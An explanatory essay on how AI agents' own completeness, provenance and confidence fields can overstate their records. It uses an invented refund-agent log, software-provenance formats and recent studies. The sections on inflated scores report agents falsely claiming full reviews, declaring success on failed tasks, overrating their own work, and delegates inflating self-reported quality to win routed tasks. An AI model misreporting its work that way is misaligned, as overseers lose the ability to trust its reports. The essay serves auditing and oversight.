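# When an AI System Grades the Completeness of Its Own Records

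## What it means for a system to grade its own records

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that act by calling tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or pay out a refund. The people responsible for an agent seldom watch it work. Instead, they read a record afterwards, meaning any file they rely on to learn what the system did. Some of these records now include fields about their own quality, such as where each entry came from, how much of the run the file covers, and how likely a reader is to be able to rebuild the run from it. The system being reviewed, or the company operating it, usually fills in those fields. Here is an invented record, abridged, from an agent that handles refunds for an online shop.

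```
run: refund-8841
  14:02:07  read_order     order 8841              label: captured
  14:02:09  issue_refund   $120 to original card   label: captured
  14:02:10  reason         "arrived damaged"       label: asserted
completeness:               0.95
reconstruction_confidence:  0.90
```

"Captured" and "asserted" are provenance labels, which describe how an entry came to be in the file. The two "captured" entries came from the harness, the software that drives the agent, runs its tool calls and usually writes its record. Because the harness sent the refund request, it was well placed to record the amount and the time, but less well placed to record whether the bank paid. The reason came from the language model, which had read the customer's message but had not seen the parcel.

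The 0.95 is harder to interpret. Suppose the harness has a list of twenty steps that a refund run should log, and it found entries for nineteen. The score is then accurate for the steps on the list, but it doesn't account for any action the list omits. Suppose also that the model produced the reconstruction confidence of 0.90 when the harness prompted it for a number at the end of the run. That figure is an untested prediction, because nobody had yet tried to rebuild the run from the file.

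The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) sorts the links in an agent's trace into those the harness emitted, those a model or a person inferred later, and those the agent itself declared. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software labels a link "declared" when the model merely asserted it, and never upgrades the label. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record in which the agent fills in its own intentions, conclusions and confidence. A separate process compares the agent's account with tool calls intercepted elsewhere and writes a fidelity score between 0 and 1 into the same set of files. The files can therefore contain both a confidence number from the agent and a fidelity score from the separate process.

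The emitter is whoever writes a record about its own conduct, whether the AI system or the team running it. A field is self-attested when its value is the emitter's own claim about the quality of its record. A witness is a party outside the emitter's control that writes its own record of the same events. The payment processor is a natural witness for the refund agent because it keeps a ledger of refunds for its own purposes. How independent a witness must be depends on whom the overseer doubts. Vispute and Kadam's interceptors write to a directory that the agent can read but not change, which is enough if the overseer is worried that the agent will misreport. This helps a regulator who doubts the company much less, because the company also runs the interceptors.

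A hash chain helps reveal tampering with a log. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, a short string computed from that entry's text that changes if the text does. If someone alters an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. But *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that computing the fingerprints requires no secret, so a person who can rewrite the whole file can recompute them all, and that no later entry protects the last one. The remedy is a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the log at one moment that another party holds. A rewritten log will not match it. *Hearsay* (2026), an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, found that none had a full tamper-evident record.

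### Completeness, occurrence and integrity

A record is complete when it contains every event of the stated kind from the stated period. It satisfies occurrence when every event in it happened. Auditors of company accounts test the two separately, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the distinction to AI agents. A record has integrity when it has not changed since it was written. Each of these three properties can fail while the other two hold.

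| What fails | What happened | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness only | The agent paid two refunds of $120 | One refund; nobody has touched the file since |
| Occurrence only | The agent paid one refund and consulted no manager | The refund, plus an entry for a manager's approval; nobody has touched the file since |
| Integrity only | The agent paid one refund | That refund; a month later an engineer replaced the customer's name with a number |

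The engineer's edit breaks a hash chain even though it is harmless and arguably good practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore strip private details before computing the fingerprints, because removing them later would break the chain. The missing refund is serious, but a hash chain will not reveal it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example in which a database crash erases the last few seconds of writes, including the authorisation for a $450 refund, and the shortened chain still passes verification.

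The word "integrity" can be misread in standards documents. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European logging standard, defines it as the "property of accuracy and completeness", a definition taken from information security. A supplier who vouches for a log's integrity in that sense promises that nothing in it is false and nothing is missing, which is a much stronger promise than that its hash chain is intact.

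Even a complete record may be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes every database call an agent made but leaves out the query and the data that came back. The log includes every event, but a reader can't work out what the agent asked for or learned. This is why the refund record has both a completeness score, which concerns whether the events are there, and a reconstruction confidence, which concerns whether enough survives about each event to rebuild the run.

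### The missing denominator

Write E for the set of events that happened and R for the set of events in the record. The true completeness of the record is

completeness = |R ∩ E| / |E|

where the bars count the members of a set. The trouble lies in the denominator. It requires a list of everything that happened, and an emitter holding such a list could simply have put the whole of it in the record. So the emitter divides by something it does have: K, the events it knew of or expected. What it publishes is |R ∩ K| / |K|.

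For the refund agent, K has twenty members and the record contains nineteen of them, so the score is 0.95. If the agent took ten more actions that the harness didn't detect, the true figure would be 19/30, or about 0.63. The published score would still be 0.95, however many actions the harness missed.

A harness can miss an agent's actions for ordinary reasons. Khare, who develops a tool for recording agent runs, lists several in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*: the recording hook starts after the session has begun, a child process runs outside the adapter, or a network request bypasses the proxy. Data can also be missing before it reaches the agent. Many tools return the first page of a long result without stating what they left out, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) argues that a stronger model cannot supply a fact that the interface never exposed. A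 refund agent that asks for a customer's previous refunds and receives only the first fifty will log the lookup as finished because nothing in the result indicates that there are more.

An emitter can report only the gaps it detects. The *K-Dense BYOK* software marks a step when a size limit has cut its record short. In the system Shaw tested, a client can be configured to let calls run when the decision service is down. It then writes a gap marker, a note that the call went ahead without a decision. An overseer should want more of these reports. But when emitters use them to score their own records, an emitter with poor instruments gives itself a higher score than one with good instruments, because it detects fewer gaps.

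A reader who has only the file cannot tell what is missing, because the file contains only what the emitter kept. If the refund record contains no approval step, perhaps nobody approved the refund, or perhaps somebody did and the entry was lost. Nian and colleagues concede that their coverage measure cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open. Markers would help with crashes and careless logging, but not with an emitter that drops the markers too. Zhao proves, under a stated model, that no log written only by the audited party can establish its own completeness.

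Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the circularity in general terms. A check applies a criterion Q to a value f(s) taken from a subject s. The check is self-attested if the subject can determine what f returns whether or not it has the property being checked. Any such check is unsound, because a subject that lacks the property can still return a value that Q accepts. In the refund case, s is the emitter, f(s) is 0.95, and Q might be a buyer's rule that completeness must be at least 0.90. If the buyer raises the threshold to 0.99, the emitter can write a higher number, so a stricter criterion cannot replace a value that the emitter does not control.

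### Inflation, error and lenient rules

A score can be higher than the truth without anybody having lied, though some people do misreport. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had seen such record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues who categorised events favourably or falsified records. This evidence is about people, so it applies more closely to the teams that run AI systems than to the systems themselves. Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may fill its reasoning fields with plausible, empty text, but they do not measure how often this happens.

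A record can be just as wrong through honest error. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a run in their own system in which the log showed an agent using up all four of its attempts at a task and failing. In fact, the harness had withheld a setting the agent program needed to load its configuration, so the program exited each time without attempting the task. Every layer had behaved as its designers specified, and the log's hash chain passed verification.

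A score can also be correct under a generous rule. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) defines the completeness of a reconstructed decision as a weighted average over seven properties. A companion pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), applies that kind of scoring to example records in eight formats, with results from 42.9% to 85.7%. None of the eight gives usable evidence of the model's reasoning, so all score zero on that property. The three formats at 85.7% therefore have full marks on the other six. If reasoning were removed from the list, which one could defend because no vendor format in the pilot exposes it, these three would rise to 100% without any change to the records, and both scores would be correct under their own rules.

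A system can give its own records a high completeness score by using a lenient rule or by writing false entries, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell which. Publishing the rule lets readers object if it is too lenient, but it doesn't help when the system writes false entries and applies the rule to them correctly.

### Logging duties and unfinished standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system, or who must write them. A company could have the required logging capability and still be unable to show that its agent paid each refund only once.

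The duty does not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to a summary by the trade federation Leaseurope. The stand-alone group covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it would include an agent that scores loan applicants. A refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

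Two standards are meant to supply the detail. The international standard on logging events in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, has been at the final-draft ballot (stage 50.20) since 28 August 2026, according to the ISO project record that Zhao cites. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Searches in early December found no later status for either. According to Smith (2026), the international standard lays the technical foundation and the European one adapts it to the AI Act. The European standard is especially important because, once the Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, about six months before the first group of duties begins.

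The May draft shows where self-grading could enter. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning", and it has the provider determine the level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A table of hazard characteristics adds requirements, such as longer retention where harm would be irreversible, but the provider makes the initial assessment. In the terms used above, the provider has a large say in what goes into K. The danger is an overclaim, which declares a record sufficient when it lacks something needed to answer the question.

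### How much direct research exists

Searches of the literature up to early December 2026 found no study that measures how often, or by how much, an emitter's completeness or confidence field overstates its record. The closest work is by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who audited their own software for release and found three self-attested checks in parts that share no code. One of them concerned a record of which gate had run, a gate being the program that decides whether a task is finished. The software filled in this record using the gate's own output, which is very nearly a provenance label written by its own subject. These three cases from one system show that people alert to the mistake can still make it, but they don't show how often it happens.

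*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions and found that the average report referred to 9.4% of the actions its session had executed. A low percentage is expected from a summary, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The study did not test completeness scores, but it does show that an agent's own account is a poor substitute for the log.

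*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) comes closer to the question because it scores "unsafe completeness", its term for presenting an incomplete result as complete. In its due-diligence scenario, a baseline that silently filtered out evidence did this every time, while one that warned of partial evidence never did. Both scored 0.583 on the answer itself, so a reader who judged them only by answer quality would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave the warning. These are baseline strategies, so the numbers do not estimate how deployed agents behave.

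## Working out what a completeness or provenance field claims

Before testing the refund record's 0.95, or any other completeness or provenance field, an auditor needs to know what is being claimed, which events and what period the claim covers, who set the field, and which value means "unknown." If the record doesn't include this information, the auditor has to look in the format's specification or the harness's documentation, or ask the emitter.

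### A percentage needs a denominator

The example so far has assumed that 0.95 means nineteen of twenty expected steps. Nothing in the record confirms this, and the emitter could have reached 0.95 in other ways.

| What the emitter counted | Count | Score if one refund entry loses its amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps that have an entry | 19 of 20 | 0.95 |
| Tool calls that have an entry | 38 of 40 | 0.95 |
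| Fields filled in, across all entries | 57 of 60 | 0.93 |
| Refund runs last month that left a record | 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

All four are reasonable to measure, but if the harness logs a refund and loses the amount, only the third score changes. The fourth doesn't describe run 8841, because knowing that 950 runs left a record in a given month doesn't help the auditor work out how much of this run's record survives.

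Suppose the auditor opens the full file, counts seventeen entries and objects. The emitter can reply that two of them cover two steps each, which makes nineteen. Unless the emitter has already committed to a list and a counting rule, it can explain away almost any count that contradicts its score. Rounding makes this worse, since 18 of 19, 20 of 21 and 21 of 22 also print as 0.95.

A field could instead read "19 of the 20 steps on refund list version 4; notify_customer missing". The auditor can open version 4 of the list, look for the nineteen entries and find that one of them isn't there. The claim still covers only K, the events the emitter expected, but unlike the bare 0.95, it can turn out to be false.

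### Completeness flags in software provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for showing how a piece of software was built, once included self-attested completeness fields but later removed them. A build platform such as GitHub Actions turns source code into a finished package and records what went into it in a file called the provenance. The platform drives the run and writes the record, as an AI agent's harness does, while the customer's own build steps do the work, as the model does.

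Version 0.2 of the provenance format had three optional true/false flags under the heading "completeness". With each flag the builder, meaning the platform, could claim that one part of the file was complete:

- `parameters`: the file captures every outside input to the build, such as the options a customer passed in.
- `environment`: the file captures the other inputs, under the builder's control, that someone would need to evaluate the build.
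- `materials`: the file lists every source file, dependency, build tool and base image that influenced the result.

Builders usually backed the `materials` flag by cutting off network access during the build, so that the build steps could not fetch anything the builder hadn't supplied. Engineers call such a build hermetic. This is a reasonable way around the missing denominator, because the builder doesn't need to detect every possible download if it has made unlisted downloads impossible. A refund agent's harness could make a similar claim about network requests if it blocked every route except its own proxy, though the claim would be only as reliable as the block.

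Readers of a version 0.2 file were supposed to treat each part as incomplete unless its flag was true, so a false, empty or missing flag all led to the same result. This default is safe, but it loses information. A builder that had detected that it missed three dependencies and one that had never checked would both produce a file without a true flag, and the reader could not tell them apart. Software that still uses the old design has the same ambiguity. Google Cloud's *Class SlsaProvenance.SlsaCompleteness (2.81.0)*, a reference page for programmers, documents the three flags under slightly older names and words each as something "the builder claims". A program that reads a flag gets only true or false, and the class provides no way to check whether the builder set it.

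Even when a completeness flag is true, how much a reader learns from the record depends on how the field is defined. The version 0.2 specification reproduces an example from GitLab, whose build software had implemented the format. It marks parameters and environment as complete and materials as incomplete. According to a comment in the example, the parameter list gives the names of the variables but always leaves their values blank, to avoid leaking secrets. So "complete" there means that every name is present. Someone investigating a bad build would learn that a setting existed but not what it was, as with the database log in *Auditable Agents*. The environment in the example lists only the runner's name, the type of executor and the processor architecture. That may well be complete under the definition, because SLSA asked builders to keep the environment small and leave out things like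 the machine's hostname.

### What replaced the flags

Version 1 of the format has no such flags. Instead, the builder's identity implies how accurate and complete the build's description is. This identity is a web address in the `builder.id` field, and it represents the platform and all the software, hardware and people that a reader has to trust for the provenance to be right. SLSA recommends that the address lead to documentation stating, among other things, the security level the platform claims, how complete and accurate each field is, and which fields the platform takes from the customer's build steps without checking. If a platform has two modes with different security properties, each mode must have its own identity.

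The levels define the minimum guarantee. In version 1.2, the current version of the specification, they range from Build Level 1, where provenance exists but anyone could forge it, to Build Level 3, where forging it would require an exploit beyond the ability of most attackers.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External parameters | Best effort | Should be complete, but some may be missing | The platform must list them all |
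| Dependencies | Best effort | Best effort; the customer's build may write the list | Best effort; the platform must generate or verify what the list contains |
| Signing key | No requirement | Normally only the platform's provenance generator can use it | Out of reach of the customer's build steps |

At SLSA Level 3, a complete list of external parameters means that an outside party has no other way to influence the build. An assessor can investigate this claim about the platform's channels by studying how the platform works. The questions SLSA suggests include how the operator ensures that every external parameter is recorded in the provenance, and how it will prevent a future design change from adding one that isn't. Both questions also apply to an agent harness, with almost no change except replacing "parameter" with "tool call".

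The requirements for dependencies are much weaker. Their completeness is "best effort" at all three levels, so even a Level 3 badge doesn't guarantee the complete dependency list that `materials: true` used to claim. Version 1.0 postponed the old Level 4, which included hermetic builds, because its requirements were likely to change. Version 1.2 mentions a complete dependency list only as a possible requirement for a future Build Level 4. A platform can still promise a complete list in its documentation, but the standard file no longer has a field for the builder to claim this for a single build.

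Under version 1, readers should treat missing, null and empty values alike, so an empty dependency list doesn't show whether the build had no dependencies or the platform didn't record them.

Little is recorded about why the flags were removed. The SLSA change history for the first release candidate has one line about it, which states that `builder.id` now implies completeness. The heading above that line describes the whole revision as a refactor "to reduce misinterpretation". The SLSA release notes for version 1.0 add that many implementers had found the older formats rigid and the intent of individual fields unclear, but they don't name the completeness flags as an example.

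One of the project's guiding principles, "Trust platforms, verify artifacts", suggests a fuller rationale. Inspecting a platform is slow manual work, so it makes sense to inspect a few platforms thoroughly and then check the many files they produce by machine. Under that principle a per-file flag adds little, because the builder's documentation already covers completeness for readers who trust the builder, and other readers have no reason to believe the flag.

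### The three-valued draft

An unpublished draft of SLSA version 1.0 restored the completeness field with three states: COMPLETE, INCOMPLETE, and unset, which meant that the builder made no claim. The draft seems to date from after the first release candidate dropped the flags, because it uses a data structure that is in the final version but not in that candidate.

The draft distinguished "no" from "don't know". Its instructions for converting old files changed `true` to COMPLETE but `false` to unset, because an old `false` had never established that anything was missing. It also told readers to treat any value they didn't recognise as unset, and advised them to ignore the field when working out a build's security level. A builder could therefore use the field to claim more than its identity guaranteed, but the claim could not raise the build's security level.

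The draft did not allow a builder to report less completeness than its identity guaranteed. Copying this rule for AI agents would be a mistake. It is defensible for a build platform, because a build that breaks the guarantee can be thrown away and run again. A refund agent that has paid a customer can't be rerun in the same way. If the harness lost two entries during the run, the overseer needs a record that shows the loss, and a field that can only raise the claim can't report it.

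The final version 1 has no three-valued field, and the proposal doesn't appear in its change history. A vendor may still add its own completeness field as an extension. The specification advises that ignoring an extension should never turn a refusal into an acceptance, which favours using extensions for positive claims rather than warnings. If "incomplete" is in an optional field and the reader's software skips fields it doesn't know, the reader gets no warning. An agent record that relies on a separate gap marker has the same risk, and is safer if the absence of the whole completeness field also counts as "unknown".

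### What a verifier does with the result

A verifier first checks version 1 provenance against its own list, which sets the highest level it will grant for each combination of signing key and builder identity. In one SLSA example, a builder claims Level 3 but the verifier's list caps it at Level 2. A builder that isn't on the list gets Level 1. The verifier then compares the build type and external parameters with the values it expects, and should normally reject the package if it finds a parameter it doesn't recognise. Checking the dependencies is optional.

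This lets the reader's own list override the emitter's claim, but it doesn't abolish self-attestation. In one of the specification's examples, a small software team uses a platform whose operator certifies itself. Level 3 also doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the platform, and version 0.2 stated more generally that "there is no option but to trust the builder". The redesign reduces the number of claims that need investigating from one per file to one per platform. An equivalent for AI agents would be worth having, though a regulator who doubts the company would still need an independent witness.

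### Completeness fields in media and software inventories

Other formats have kept explicit completeness fields, and they differ in how precisely they say what is complete.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for signed histories of images, video and other media. Editing software can include an actions assertion, a list of what it did to the file, such as cropping it or adjusting the colours. The second version of that assertion has an optional true/false field, `allActionsIncluded`, where true means the list contains every action performed. A validator can check the signature and confirm that nobody has altered the list since signing, but both checks still pass if the software left a crop off the list.

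CycloneDX is an OWASP Foundation format for software bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a program. Its "compositions" section attaches a value to named parts of the inventory. "Complete" means that no further components, services or dependencies "are known to exist", so it is openly a claim about K. "Incomplete" means that more exist. "Unknown" usually means that the supplier tried to reach a conclusion and couldn't, and "not_specified" means that it has made no statement. Narrower versions of "incomplete" have names that are easy to misread. `incomplete_first_party_only` means that the inventory covers only the supplier's own components, so the gaps are in other parties' components.

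The scope of a completeness claim is also explicit. When a supplier marks an application's assembly as complete, the claim covers the application's direct parts but not the parts inside them, so each direct part needs its own completeness statement.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for similar inventories, goes further. In version 3.0, each completeness value applies to a single relationship, such as "this package depends on these two libraries", and can be `complete`, `incomplete` or `noAssertion`. SPDX also has an element for "none", so a supplier can state that a package has no dependencies instead of leaving an ambiguous empty list.

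| Format | Claim of completeness | Known gap | No knowledge or no claim | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA actions | `true` | No separate value | Field absent | One list of actions |
| CycloneDX compositions | `complete` | `incomplete` and narrower variants | `unknown`, `not_specified` | Named parts of an inventory |
| SPDX 3.0 relationships | `complete` | `incomplete` | `noAssertion` | One relationship |

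CycloneDX and SPDX define what the values mean and leave the buyer to decide which to accept. A cautious buyer can apply the old rule from software provenance and treat everything except an explicit "complete" as incomplete. The original value is still worth keeping, because a supplier who writes "incomplete" should be able to describe what is missing, while one who writes "unknown" has to find out.

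The SPDX approach suits agent records well. Instead of scoring a whole run at 0.95, the harness could record that run 8841 issued one refund, of $120, and that this list of refunds is complete. This claim covers much less than the percentage appears to, but it covers what the shop most needs to know, and the shop could check it against the payment processor's ledger in a minute.

### Labels for where an entry came from

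The four questions asked of a completeness field also apply to a provenance label, which describes how something got into the record rather than what the record contains. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* has four labels: instrumented (emitted by the harness), inferred, declared and derived. "Derived" suits values that software calculates from other entries, such as the total refunds paid in a run. A derived value can be no more reliable than its inputs, so an auditor needs to see the inputs and the rule that combined them.

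The refund record's "captured" is roughly the survey's "instrumented", and its "asserted" is roughly "declared". But the survey labels the links between events, while the refund record labels the events themselves. The harness captured the order lookup at 14:02:07 and the refund at 14:02:09. Both labels may be right, but they don't show that the agent paid because of what it found in the order. The stated reason, "arrived damaged", is timestamped 14:02:10, one second after the payment request. The model may have settled on that reason before paying and written it down late, or it may have supplied a plausible reason for something it had already done. The connection between the reason and the refund is declared, regardless of how the two events are labeled.

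A label can also cover too much. The `issue_refund` entry has one label for at least two facts, the amount and the destination, and the harness can read both from the request it sent. If a developer later adds the customer's stated problem to the entry, that text will also be labelled "captured", although the harness captured only what the model wrote. An auditor should therefore ask whether a label applies to the entry, to each field or to the link between entries. If one label covers information from several origins, the auditor should assume the weakest.

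A label's reliability also depends on who assigned it. Software that labels data by the route it arrived through is more reliable than a model describing its own output, and an outsider who has checked the labels is more reliable still. The gate record that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own system is a warning here. A missing label should mean "origin unknown". If the software fills blanks with "captured", any bug that leaves a label blank will make the record look better than it is.

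### The Auditability Card

None of these fields describes the harness itself, and an auditor needs that description to interpret them. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for agent systems. Their paper distinguishes five dimensions of auditability:

- Action recoverability: whether a reader can recover what the agent did.
- Lifecycle coverage: whether the evidence extends over all the phases of a run.
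- Policy checkability: whether a reader can test the actions against the rules that applied.
- Responsibility attribution: whether a reader can trace an action to whoever was responsible for it.
- Evidence integrity: whether the evidence has stayed unaltered.

Assessing each dimension separately prevents a strong result on one from being mistaken for a strong result on another. The refund system might do very well on evidence integrity because it has a hash chain and outside checkpoints. It might also do badly on responsibility attribution because all its staff share one login, and a single score of 0.95 would hide that weakness.

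A card of this kind can do for a harness what the documentation behind `builder.id` does for a build platform. It can list the routes by which the agent can act, mark those the harness observes, and describe what happens when logging fails. It can't show that the disk filled up halfway through run 8841, so the auditor needs the run's own record for that. If the company fills in the card, the card is self-attested too. But an assessor can examine it once and test its statements, for instance by starting a child process outside the adapter and checking whether the harness detects it.

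### Checking the refund record

Here are the four questions applied to the refund record. The answers use the circumstances supposed earlier.

| Field | What it asserts | What it covers | Who set it | Value for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `captured`, on the refund | The harness sent this request | One entry, up to the moment of sending | Harness | None defined |
| `asserted`, on the reason | The model gave this reason | The text, and not its truth or its link to the refund | Harness | None defined |
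| `completeness: 0.95` | 19 of 20 expected steps have an entry | Steps on the harness's list, in this run | Harness | None defined |
| `reconstruction_confidence: 0.90` | The model expects that a reader could rebuild the run | Unclear: the payment, the decision or both | Model | None defined |

The last column is the easiest to repair and perhaps the most urgent. An emitter that cannot write "unknown" has to write something else, such as a number between 0 and 1 if the program requires one. The third row also shows how much the auditor had to learn from outside the file, since the record includes neither the list nor its length.

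After asking, the auditor might get the emitter to replace the two scores with something like this:

```
steps_recorded:             19 of 20, refund list version 4
steps_missing:              notify_customer
period:                     session start to session end
observed:                   tool calls sent through the harness
not_observed:               child processes; direct network requests
refunds_issued:             1 (list complete)
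set_by:                     harness
reconstruction_confidence:  not tested
```

With the new version, the auditor knows to ask whether the customer received a notification, whether the agent could start child processes at all, and whether the payment processor's ledger also shows exactly one refund. The new version still looks worse than the old one, because it lists a missing step and two blind spots and no longer includes the reassuring 0.90. If the emitter can't supply one of these lines, the auditor should write "not established" beside the field and give it no weight until somebody can.

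## How and when self-reported scores become inflated

Once an auditor knows what the refund record's 0.95 is supposed to count, they need to check whether it is too high. The emitter may have written a false value or chosen a lenient counting rule. The model's 0.90 for reconstruction could also be an honest overestimate of how much a reader could rebuild. There are no direct measurements of completeness fields, so the evidence comes from closely related cases.

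### False claims of full coverage

The closest case is a test of agents that review files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to five jobs each, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to describe how they had scoped their reviews. All the files fitted in the models' context windows, and nobody pressed the agents to hide anything. The researchers then checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had seen, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even a single line unique to it.

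Even by that generous rule, 67.9% of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% included an explicit claim of a full review, 27.5% did not mention the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. The false claims are much like an agent giving itself a completeness score of 1.00 when its own context contains evidence to the contrary. Runs with false claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in their files, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Runs that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was unfinished.

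Models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest. A compulsory completeness field would require models to report on coverage, but nobody has tested what the models that often leave gaps unmentioned would write in it.

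The measure compares what an agent reported with what it did, so it doesn't reveal intent. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look finished, though they did not test this. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained the model to admit failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

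These rates describe long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. A short refund run gives an agent less to skip, but its claims may be no more reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports more false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. In AppWorld, one of its test suites, an agent signals completion by writing to a database, which resembles filling in a field more closely than a closing message does. AppWorld agents that gave explicit completion signals had declared success in 75.8% of their failures.

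### A convenient choice of what counts

The file reviews also show how much a counting rule can change a score. 32.1% of the runs were complete when counted by files, but only 19.3% were when counted by lines. Of the runs that had touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the text. Smyth and colleagues chose the lenient rule to avoid accusing agents unfairly. A vendor could use the same rule, and report an equally accurate count, to make its agent look thorough.

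The refund team could do something similar. If version 5 of its list leaves out `notify_customer`, the one missing step, the same file's score rises from 0.95 to 1.00. The change may be legitimate, perhaps because another system now sends the notifications, so an auditor should ask for both lists and the date when the team finalized the rule. A list that changed after the run deserves more suspicion than one published beforehand. Changing the weights in an average can also raise the score without removing anything from the list.

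### Estimates that are too optimistic

The refund model's 0.90 is a prediction about its own work, and several studies have compared such predictions with results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each patch and stated the probability that it was correct.

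| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Those models are no longer the strongest, but a newer one made the same kind of error. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving. After the researchers removed problems that already had solutions or were badly posed, 87 remained. The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because a model that picks problems for which its own estimate is high will tend to pick ones it has overestimated.

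Models aren't always overconfident, though. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester at 0.105. But judging whether a reader could rebuild a long run is probably closer to Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks than to a quiz.

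Inflated ratings can still help an overseer decide where to look first. In the mathematics study, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. The ratings were much less useful in the software study. When a good patch and a bad one were picked at random, the good patch had the higher rating only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and chance would give 50%. Asking the second agent to look for bugs before rating a patch reduced the overconfidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the ratings of good and bad patches about equally, so the ratings were more realistic but no more useful for telling good patches from bad ones.

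A confidence field can also contain no information. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and deliberately corrupted some, for example by flipping a sign or swapping digits. The software had already computed each claim's confidence from surface features of the text, such as whether it contained a formula character, and never updated it, so the value could not reflect the corruption. The correlation between confidence and corruption was 0.04, and confidence averaged 0.853 for corrupted claims and 0.848 for clean ones. The error rate was 15.1% when using only the most confident 20% of claims and 16.1% when using 90%.

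Raja calls this result "a floor, not a finding", because no model had assessed anything. It is not evidence about real model confidence, but it is a useful warning for anyone reading a record, because the values look like plausible confidence scores and only the documentation explains how the software made them. If the refund harness set its reconstruction confidence before the run ended, the 0.90 could not reflect an entry the harness lost afterwards.

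### Choosing agents by their own scores

Inflation does more damage when somebody uses the scores to choose between the systems that reported them. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated a router that hands tasks to one of ten agents, whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven agents reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Prakash compared three ways of assigning 100 tasks.

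| How the router chose | Average quality of the work | Tasks that went to an inflating delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-claimed score | 0.55 | 100% |
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest true quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash calls the third condition "attested", meaning that someone other than the delegate has verified the score. But the simulation had no verifier and gave the router the true quality directly. The 0.95 is therefore an upper limit on what verification could achieve. A real verifier would make mistakes and might take months to notice that a delegate had changed.

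For the router to do worse than random in this pool, a delegate must inflate its score by more than about 0.27. To get the work, an inflating delegate must claim more than the best honest one, which claims about 0.95. If it adds only 0.15, its true quality must be above 0.80 to win, so the router still gets better work than the random average of 0.68. A delegate whose true quality is below that average must add more than about 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27.

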